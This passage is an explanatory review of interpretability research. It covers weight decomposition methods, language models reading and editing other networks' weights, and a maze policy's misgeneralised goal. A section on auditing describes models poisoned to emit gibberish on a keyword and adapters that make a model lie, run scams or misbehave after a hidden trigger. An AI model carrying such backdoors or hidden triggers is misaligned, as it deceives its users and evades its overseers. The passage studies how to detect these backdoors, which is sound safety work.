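A separate network, trained along with the components, decides which ones the model needs. It reads the model's activations and gives every component an importance score g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training penalises high scores, so a component gets one only if removing it would do damage. To check the scores, the method multiplies each component by a strength

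m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. A component with a score of 1 always stays at full strength. One with a score of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and the model's output should stay nearly the same. In the row split above, scoring the second component 0 on the input (1, 0) would allow a strength of one half. The output would then be (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), so training would raise the score.

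A test that only removed all the unneeded components together would be much easier to pass. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a decomposition could pass it with one invented component per training example, each giving the right output on its own, plus one more component that makes the total equal the weights. Each example would then need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. This trick fails if the test also tries keeping some of the unneeded components, because those made for other examples then interfere.

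There are too many combinations to try them all, and versions of the method have differed partly in how they choose among them. In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, whose components each took up as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition followed later that year, using rank-one terms and choosing r at random. Researchers tested both mainly on toy networks. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD for short), keeps the random test and adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that change the output most.

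Tests that set the components' strengths at random can miss serious faults. Suppose an input doesn't need 100 of the components, and at full strength half of them add 0.1 to an output and half subtract 0.1. Keeping all 100 or removing all 100 gives an error of 0. Random strengths typically give an error of about 0.3, because most of the differences cancel. An adversary can keep every component that adds and remove every one that subtracts, which gives an error of 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could find ablations that made the model do worse than random guessing.

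But an adversary that could choose r freely for each text would be too strict a test. A network that stores many circuits in the same units always has some faint interference between them, and the adversary could add up this noise into a large error on any one input. In their main evaluation, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it can only exploit faults that recur across the batch.

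### The components of the small model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that turn tokens into activations and back. They allowed up to 38,912 components, of which training used 9,972. On average, the model needs 205 of those 9,972 components (2.1%) at each token.

They scored the reassembled model by its average −ln(p) for the actual next token. They also worked out how far through its own training the original model reached the same score:

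| Version of the model | Score | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded components at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components scored above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components scored above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The gap between scores of 2.94 and 2.71 is larger than it looks, because the original model passed 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. The components that the method marks as needed therefore leave out much of what the model learned later.

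The adversary does more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities and would be roughly 8 here if one model gave all 50,277 possible tokens equal probability. The adversary reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The components meet the third demand only against a fairly weak adversary. The researchers acknowledge this and don't know how much robustness is enough.

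Individual components often have a recognisable function. In the second layer's attention, one component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and another responds to the word "it". Together they make later tokens such as "is" attend to an earlier "it". This mechanism is crude, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Another pair of components in the same layer makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Earlier work usually attributed this behaviour to a single "previous token head", so here the components describe the layer better than its heads do.

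### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the model's four non-attention layers with transcoders or with the needed components. For a given number of active parts, the components lost less accuracy than transcoders that had learned to copy each layer separately. VPD, however, trains on the model's final output. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, the best of them beat VPD, but only under the conditions they had trained in:

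| Method | Rise in score when tested as trained | Rise when tested the other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on the original model's activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations that earlier transcoders had distorted | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders trained on distorted activations apparently learn to correct one another's errors, which the original layers don't need to do. This is better evidence for VPD than the sparsity comparison, because a faithful copy of a layer should work on both original and distorted activations.

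To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to identify the inactive one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Components with importance scores above 0.1 did about as well as transcoders that copied each layer separately, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Including components with lower scores made the results much worse.

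They also varied the number of available components from half to four times the usual amount. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time (counted slightly differently from the 9,972 above), whereas transcoders used more features when more were available. This supports the claim that VPD doesn't split components needlessly.

A second test gives weaker evidence for the same claim. In a small set of transcoders, 57% of features closely resembled more than one feature in a larger set, compared with 2.7% of VPD components. But VPD components from different runs rarely resemble each other closely, so few of them could have had two matches anyway.

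Their differences between runs are a problem for the method. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points and found the most similar component in another run for each component. The average similarity, which is 1 for an exact match, was:

| What they compared | Average similarity of the best match |
| --- | --- |
| Patterns that VPD components read | 0.52 |
| Patterns that VPD components write | 0.48 |
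| Whole VPD components | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD components before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders that copied each layer separately | 0.81 |

The matches are far better than chance, but the runs clearly didn't find the same 10,000 mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many equally faithful decompositions may exist, which is the identifiability problem again. They may be right, and faithfulness matters more than consistency. Still, a component from a single run reflects one way of dividing up the weights, and another run might divide the same computation differently.

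### Two circuits

For the text "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next token. Bushnaq and colleagues searched in two ways for the components needed for this prediction. One search only required a set of components to give the right answer by itself. The other also required the set to hold up against an adversary.

The easier search returned six components, which form two paths. In one, the first layer detects that "princess" is female, and the last layer's attention carries this information to the next token. In the other, the third layer detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These six components alone give "her" a probability of 0.895.

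But that probability is higher than the model's own 0.586, which suggests that something is missing, as with Towell and Shavlik's rules. When an adversary set the strengths of the other components, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary returned 150 components, and with these the probability under attack was 0.443.

The two paths exist in the model, since removing the component that carries "female" made "his" the most likely next word. But the six components leave out the parts that make other words less likely. When "prince" replaced "princess", 95 of the 150 components appeared again. The easier search gave another set of six, and when the researchers ran only these on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". The researchers suggest that male pronouns are the default unless something contradicts them.

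The bracket circuit shows that the easier test can be misleading. After an opening angle bracket and "u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The second layer's attention moves information about the opening bracket to the current token. The third layer's attention relies partly on that information to attend to the bracket again, and components in the third and fourth layers then determine which kind of closing bracket matches. The adversarial search kept 158 components.

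When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention components from the real model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed them from the set of 158 components and ran only the rest, it stayed near 1. The second result alone would suggest that the second layer's attention doesn't matter. When they removed the third layer's attention components, the model still predicted a closing bracket of some sort, but the probability of a round one rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

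### Editing a component by hand

A component that reads one pattern and writes another should be easy to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. In one of these, they replaced the pattern it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o".

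They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that learns a small change to the weights from examples. With 947 examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and across the whole data set. With ten examples, it caused fewer near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers call their test "cherry picked" because they chose a task that only a few components seemed to handle. The test shows that a person can predict the effect of changing a component, at least in a favourable case, but LoRA is the better tool when there are enough examples.

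### Decomposing only part of a model

The method is expensive, even on a model this small. Going by the published dimensions, the network that assigns importance scores has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model it explains. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the cost by decomposing only what a model uses on a chosen set of texts. (Sharkey also worked on VPD.)

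Simply running VPD on those texts gives components that fail elsewhere. If the tiny layer from earlier only received (1, 0), the component [[1, 7], [1, 7]] would seem correct, because it gives the layer's output, (1, 1). But removing it from the layer would change the output for (0, 1) from (1, −1) to (−6, −8).

Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on the chosen texts and on general text at the same time. VPD tries to shrink the remainder Δ, but here Δ holds everything they aren't trying to explain. On the chosen texts, an adversary can weaken or remove Δ, so the components must account for the model's behaviour without relying on it. On general text, Δ stays on, and training penalises any component that the model still needs there. This discourages components like [[1, 7], [1, 7]], because the model would need them on other inputs too.

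They tried this on the same four-layer model, using only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computing operations of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. A model made of only these components gave predictions fairly close to the original's on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6), but its predictions on other languages were far from the original's (2 or more).

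The method also worked on a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting those that handle tokens. The researchers chose two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and found 248 components. Removing the ones specific to these lines stopped the model from completing either line correctly and barely changed its predictions on other text. When they swapped the outputs within two pairs of components, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

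This is a better test than deletion, because training had rewarded components that could be safely removed but not ones that could be rewired. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best result from many attempts. In the four-layer model, two runs on the same two lines also agreed strongly, unlike the full decompositions. But the researchers point out that short memorised phrases are easy targets, and warn that when a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the method may leave one of them in Δ.

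### Tying components to activations

One matrix can be split in many ways. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, return to activations to solve this problem. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), links each component to one feature of the activations, and the component is active only when that feature is on. ASPD trains the features to rebuild the activations and the active components to rebuild the output of their own matrix. VPD, by contrast, learns only from the model's final output, where a component in an early layer of a deep model may have little visible effect.

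They tested both methods on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. They used the same odd-one-out test, and they also removed components to see how well the change stayed within a chosen feature, compared with removing random ones:

| Model | Odd-one-out, VPD | Odd-one-out, ASPD | Edit against random, VPD | Edit against random, ASPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
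| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were no easier to interpret than chance. This result is serious because VPD's main claimed benefit is that it finds meaningful parts. However, it comes from the designers of a competing method, who decomposed a single matrix in each model, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of their model's matrices together. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that several settings need careful tuning for each new model.

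ASPD scales partly because it drops two requirements. Its components don't have to add up to the model's weights, and the model's behavior doesn't have to stay the same when unneeded components are removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements and found that they often lowered the scores. But the scores measure how coherent the components are and how precisely edits work, while the requirements are meant to make the components faithful to the model. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, so Bushnaq and colleagues' objections to transcoders may apply to ASPD as well.

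There is some evidence that ASPD finds real mechanisms. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and studied how the model handles sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, where it has to give the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had described the circuit for this task head by head. ASPD found components for the circuit's main steps, including detecting a repeated name and steering attention away from it. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely stopped the steering. Some components were less specific than Cao and colleagues had hoped, such as one for "the token after a name" instead of "the token after John".

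### From components to an algorithm

A list of components doesn't show what they compute together. Suppose one component adds 2 to a ReLU unit's input and another subtracts 1.5. The unit outputs 0.5 when both are active, 2 with only the first, and 0 with only the second. The language model's units use a smoother curve than ReLU, but the effect of each component still depends on which others are active.

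Bushnaq and colleagues' circuit diagrams do not show this. Each arrow gives the strength of one component's influence on another for one text, and the arrows are not enough to calculate the model's output. The researchers say they have not yet fully explained the model's computation. They report early signs that components interact more simply than they might, but call this evidence far from definitive. Their penalties reward a short description of the weights in use, which they note is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation.

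Size makes this harder, because the princess sentence needs 150 components for a single word. The researchers followed only the two strongest paths. They had a language model label each component in about eight words, using up to 30 example texts, but some labels missed an obvious part of a component's role.

The rule for when the model needs a component is also hidden inside the large network that assigns importance scores. Bushnaq and colleagues partly worked out this rule for the component that responds to verbs like "is". That component is active on most such verbs but usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because it affects attention only when a matching component is active on an earlier word. The rule is readable, although it has exceptions. A person had to find it by comparing examples, and the small model has nearly 10,000 components.

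## Language models that read other networks' weights

Finding the rule behind each component by hand is slow, and a language model can read numbers much faster than a person. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could tell what a small network did from its weights. Given one network's 17,253 weights as plain text, and no tools, Astra correctly concluded with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra also wrote the weights of working game-playing networks without training them.

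Takehi and colleagues use "weight-space programming" to mean a language model reading, writing or editing weights by reasoning about them. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for programs that a language model writes to edit a trained network.

The post describes eight experiments, and Astra had much more help in some than in others. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the post's summary hides this difference, and lists what each experiment allowed:

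| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | weights as text | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | weights as text | 3 of 3 |
| Name the language of a network's training text | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a controller that can't get a car over a ramp | 172,000 | weights as text, one recorded failure | success rose from 0% to 100% |
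| Write networks for three simple games | 20,000 | no tools | beat a trained network in one of the three |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs of the network | beat trained networks |
| Find which of two language models flatters its users | 270 million | Python | failed |
| The same, with the models' attention patterns | 270 million | Python, up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
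| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python, up to 50 runs of the network | score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra read raw weights as text only when it named games and shapes and repaired the car controller. Every experiment on a language model used Python. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that the claims about reading rest on only four correctly named games and three correctly named shapes. However, Takehi and colleagues released complete logs of every experiment, which let other people check the results within days.

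### Naming the game

Four researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, started checking the results the day after the post appeared. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports what they found in three days. They gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of each of the four game-playing networks (for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) three times. Each model named the right game all 12 times. On the three networks that draw shapes, Astra was right in all 9 trials and Opus 5.5 in 8.

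The researchers then shuffled the weights within each matrix. This changed the weights' positions but not their values or the size of the network. Both models fell to chance, so they had been using the positions of the weights.

The tests on shuffled networks also showed that some models were guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly named 11 of 28 games and shapes from real networks, but also 4 of 14 from shuffled ones. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, typically with 80% confidence. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, seems to have read something from the weights, since it was right in 50 of 132 attempts on real networks and 17 of 116 on shuffled ones. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. By July 2026, its successor Opus 5 got 28 of 29 right.

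### Writing a network and reading it back

Astra's networks play games from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari games. Each network has 600 inputs (the positions of six kinds of object on a 10 × 10 grid), two hidden layers of 32 units, and six outputs, one per action, for a total of 20,486 weights. Astra received a description of the game and its source code, and wrote all the weights in one reply.

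Its Breakout network scored 517 in the original experiment, while a network of the same design trained with PPO for 500 million steps scored 25. The Turing researchers' three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. They think the PPO network was probably poorly tuned, since other researchers have reported 679 with PPO on this game.

They also checked whether Astra was remembering a Breakout network from its own training. They made one version of the game with left and right swapped and another with the board upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 on the first and 0.0 on the second, but the networks it wrote for these versions averaged 515 on both.

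The researchers then asked several models for the same strategy as a Python program and as a network. The average scores on Breakout were:

| Model | Released | Python program | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

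(Opus 5.5 ran out of room before writing any weights in two of its three attempts, which count as zero. Its one finished network scored 336.)

Opus 5 could already write a strong program but not a strong network, so the new ability seems to be translating a program into weights. Omlin and Giles did this for state machines using a fixed procedure.

To test this, the researchers tried to reverse the translation by asking two AI agents, one running Opus 5.5 and the other Astra, to each rewrite Astra's Breakout network as Python code. The agents had the network's weights and the game's rules and source code. The researchers let them analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Nothing enforced these instructions, but another agent later confirmed that both had followed them. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

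Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. The agents also agreed on how the network works:

1. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving.
2. Four other units predict the column where the ball will land, including bounces off the walls.
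3. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

This matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the network. Neither agent found any connection to the bricks, which the network doesn't use. In a second test, the agents were told nothing about the game, and their programs still reproduced the network's output for every possible board. This is strong evidence that the programs are faithful to the network, because the agents worked from the weights and assigned a function to each unit that the network uses. A tree copied from a network's moves could match as many states without describing any of the units.

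The test worked because Astra had written the network as a set of rules. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer have any effect. The weights into the second layer are between 200 and 1,000, so large that its units are always fully on or fully off. On the logistic curve from the first section, a sum of 3 gives 0.95, and a slightly different sum gives a slightly different output. A sum of 200 gives 1 to more decimal places than a computer stores, so an if-statement can replace the unit without changing its output. Opus 5.5's own network used weights of 3 and −3 at this stage, and its translation into rules was exact only for boards that can occur in a real game.

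The agents did equally well with the weaker networks that Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5 had written. The programs matched these networks in every state, even where the networks made mistakes. But language models wrote all four networks, so the test is weak evidence about networks that learned from examples. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, and most are small, with a median size of 0.08. Crayton's model read trained networks as well as compiled ones, but those trained networks were tiny and implemented known strategies.

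Some tasks have no short program to translate. The Turing researchers asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same design gets 97%. Astra had built detectors for strokes, loops and bars and matched them against several hand-drawn versions of each digit. Toumbourou (2026, *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*) had Claude Fable 5.2 set the 5,994 weights of another digit network, and found the same kind of hand-crafted design there and in Astra's Go network. People can read such networks because they lack the features that make trained networks hard to read.

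### What the first layer gives away

The networks whose games Astra named were trained with PPO, so reading them is a better test. But the prompt made part of the task easy by labelling the five kinds of object that the inputs represent, for example "agent" and "moving objects". Each network has 500 inputs, one for each kind of object on each square of a 10 × 10 grid, and 32 units in its first layer. So 500 × 32 = 16,000 of its 17,253 weights connect a known kind of object on a known square to a unit.

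Training changes each of these weights in proportion to the activation of its input, so a weight whose input is always 0 keeps its small starting value. In Breakout, the paddle stays in the bottom row, so training changes only the 320 weights for that row out of the 3,200 for the paddle's position. The large weights therefore show where each kind of object has been.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to draw a heatmap of each network, showing the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each input. Breakout's paddle appears as a row at the bottom, and the corridors of Pac-Man's maze are visible. He argues that people could identify at least three of the four games from these heatmaps. One reader disagreed that the games are obvious from the heatmaps, and Goedecke is impressed that Astra could do the arithmetic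 without Python. Still, the heatmaps show that the games can be named without knowing how the networks choose their moves.

Astra is also good at recognising images from lists of numbers. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, turned an image of a playing card into a list of 45,000 colour values and gave Astra the list without the image's width or height. Astra correctly guessed that the card was probably the jack of spades.

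The Turing researchers designed a better test using three games that had not been part of the original experiment. They trained a network on each game for a billion steps and gave its weights to Astra three times:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed | Its name for the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whac-A-Mole, in which the player stands on a mole and uses the "do nothing" action to hit it | nine holes in a grid, some of them dangerous | which action hits a mole | Whac-A-Mole (3 of 3) |
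| An asteroid falls onto a spaceship that shoots at it | a moving target on the bottom row, hazards to avoid, and that "up" does nothing | that the ship fires the hazards | Frogger (3 of 3) |
| A shooter on the middle row fires up and down at targets | in one attempt, that "up" and "down" fire shots | in two attempts, that the player shoots at all; in all three, that missed shots come back round the screen | similar to Asterix (2 of 3), a shooting gallery (1 of 3) |

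Astra was clearly reading these particular networks. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained much less, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. But it mostly missed the rules of the game. In Whac-A-Mole, the "do nothing" action has the lowest bias, so Astra concluded that the player avoids it, but that action is the one that hits the moles.

The exception is the attempt in which Astra worked out the shooting. It reasoned that the player never leaves the middle row, yet "up" and "down" have strong and specialised weights, so these actions must do something other than move the player. It gave this interpretation 64% confidence. This reasoning goes beyond a heatmap because it combines where the player can be with how the network uses its actions. But it happened in only one of three attempts on one game.

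The shape-drawing networks had the same weakness in their last layer. Maier notes that this layer connects units directly to pixels, so its weights already look much like the picture. Astra named the shapes correctly but drew outlines, whereas the networks draw filled shapes.

### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might one day audit other models without running them, which would be useful if running a dangerous model is itself a risk. The Turing researchers tried this by training pairs of small language models, each with 190 million weights, and poisoning one model in each pair so that it wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra had to identify the poisoned model. It could open the weight files but could not run code.

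They also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves. Some gave the model a harmless personality, such as a gloomy one, while others made it lie constantly or run a scam. In a harder version of the test, the harmful adapters made the model misbehave only after a trigger.

| Which one is suspicious? | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
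| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | no better than chance |

(Astra's two figures for the hidden trigger come from two settings for how long it reasons. Qwen's figures for the poisoned models leave out attempts that hit a limit on length.)

Guessing, which would be right half the time, would get at least 7 of 10 correct about 17% of the time, so that result is weak. It would get at least 23 of 32 correct only about 1% of the time. Even when Astra picked the right model, it never found the keyword or described what the poisoned or malicious model did.

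Its perfect score is explained by how the gibberish was made. The tokens were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens that almost never occur in normal text. The embeddings of these special tokens still looked like random starting values in the clean model, but training had changed them in the poisoned one. Astra detected this in every attempt but identified the special tokens as the trigger, when they were probably traces of the gibberish. As with the Breakout heatmap, weights changed by training show which inputs occurred, but not what the network does with them.

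The two models in this test were also trained separately from the start, so they differed a lot. The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with small changes spread over all its weights. Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that this model had learned to stop writing early.

A model trained specifically for this task may do better. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) presents adapters that let a language model describe how further training has changed it, including hidden behaviours that depend on a trigger. But the adapter for one kind of change did not work on the other kind the researchers tested, so the method's success also depends on knowing roughly what to look for.

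### Arithmetic and familiar answers

The games came with labelled inputs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested Claude Opus 5.5 without such labels, on networks that classify small images and have about 125,000 weights. The prompt included every weight as text and the fact that the images had red, green and blue channels, but not the names of the classes.

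Some of the model's deductions were impressive. For example, it correctly concluded that one network had trained for about three steps. The networks keep running averages of how much certain activations vary. By default, such an average starts at 1, and each training step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the latest measurement. If the measurements are close to 0, three steps leave about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and this network's values were near that.

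The language model also correctly inferred that some networks had been trained on grey images, although the prompt described the images as coloured. In a grey image the red, green and blue values are the same, so training changes the weights for all three channels by the same amount, and the differences between channels stay as they were at the start. The model found that none of these differences was larger than the random starting values allow. This test is not conclusive, because two networks trained on colour photos of fast food also passed it.

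The model was much worse at identifying what the outputs meant. It correctly identified the dataset as CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos in ten classes, and found that the weights separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the rest. In the usual class order, those four are vehicles and the other six are animals. The researcher moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing the network's accuracy. The model found the two groups in their new places but still named the outputs in the usual order, so it was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, for example calling automobile and truck "deer" and "horse".

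The same thing happened with unfamiliar data. The model described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos, and labelled its output for trees "frog". It had found a real feature in the weights that responds to green and favours that output. It also identified all three fast-food networks as CIFAR-10 networks, and one answer stated that the choice was based on how common CIFAR-10 is.

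The paper describes this as local arithmetic plus prior knowledge of well-known data sets. This fits the Turing results, in which Astra described the asteroid game almost exactly and then called it Frogger. But most of the tests ran once, on one model. Nobody asked the model to compute an output for a given input, which would have been the most direct test of whether it can follow a network's computation. Tracing 125,000 weights in one reply without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. According to several of its replies, the model read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the layers between them.

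### Edits as a test of understanding

An edit that has the intended effect is stronger evidence that a model understands a network than a correct name, which can be a good guess. The best example with raw weights is the car controller, which had to back up before jumping a ramp and had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra read its weights and a record of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The edited controller succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. Crayton's smaller model mostly failed to repair much smaller networks. Astra may be much better at this, or the controller's fault may have been easier to fix, and one edit on one task isn't enough to tell which.

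The much larger improvement to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million weights, came from different methods. The model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. According to Goedecke, Astra wrote four pairs of texts and used them to measure which weights contributed to the repetition. It then subtracted one pattern from 131,072 weights in two layers. The share of maths answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the share that were correct rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

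These figures suggest that Astra had identified a real cause of the looping. But it had Python and could run the model on practice problems, so the result is not evidence that it can understand a model from its raw weights. Takehi and colleagues agree that the edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve another small model that rarely loops, the score barely changed (from 6.8% to at most 7.7%). In another attempt, with 25 practice runs of the model instead of 50, Astra reached only 14.1%. The Turing researchers cite an independent analysis that found the gain shrinks sharply with other settings for how the model picks its words.

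Goedecke says a competent researcher would have taken the same steps. That seems right, and another of the experiments supports it. With Python but without running the networks, Astra found every attention head that copies earlier text in three small language models, and made no false identifications. It multiplied the weight matrices together, a method that Elhage and colleagues had published and that the prompt did not mention. This is the most convincing reading of trained language models in the post, because Takehi and colleagues checked the result against the networks' measured behaviour. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the work, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra probably learned this ability from earlier experiments by people.

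## Goals and characters located inside trained networks

A network can competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Knowing which game a network plays is therefore not enough to identify its goal. The best-studied example is a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues trained with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, they always placed the cheese within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went past it towards the top-right corner.

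In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the network's goals in its behaviour and then in its activations. The network has 3.5 million weights and chooses each move from a picture of the maze.

### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the top-right area and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some square, the fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical formula using three distances did better:

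| Distances in the formula | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal and that the layout of the maze influences which one. They also suggest that the network's pursuit is triggered by cheese that looks close in the picture, because only the number of steps should matter to a player that wants the cheese quickly. The evidence for this is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance from fork to cheese lowered the formula's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When they fitted the formula to 13 networks trained with corner areas of different sizes, this distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

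Another network trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, and a second with the cheese always within the 2 × 2 squares at that corner. Neither pursued cheese outside the top-right area, so networks developed a tendency to seek the cheese itself only when its position varied more during training.

### The signal that tracks the cheese

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese. To test these 11, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

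They then removed the cheese and wrote a high value into the channels at a square of their choice. In many mazes, the network walked towards that square after they had changed a single activation out of 32,768. To measure this, they multiplied the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path and took the average per step (the geometric mean), so that long and short paths are comparable. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the scores averaged over all squares were:

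| Change | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| One activation in one channel | 0.647 |
| One activation in each of the 11 channels | 0.695 |

A score of 0.695 implies a 2.6% chance (0.695¹⁰) of reaching a square ten steps away without a wrong move, although the network may still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the corner were especially hard to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding cheese that Mini and colleagues did not identify.

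Another test raises doubts about the 11 channels themselves. Mini and colleagues measured how much replacing activations changed the probabilities of moves across whole mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The 11 channels must carry something besides the position of the cheese, because otherwise the 0.88% should be close to zero. Mini and colleagues think they may have picked channels that strongly influence moves in general.

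They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

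In most of the examples shown, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. This suggests that the intervention stops the network from detecting the cheese but leaves its tendency to seek cheese intact. The marked square is a goal because later computation turns it into moves, and nobody has traced that computation in this network as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban.

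### Directions for character traits

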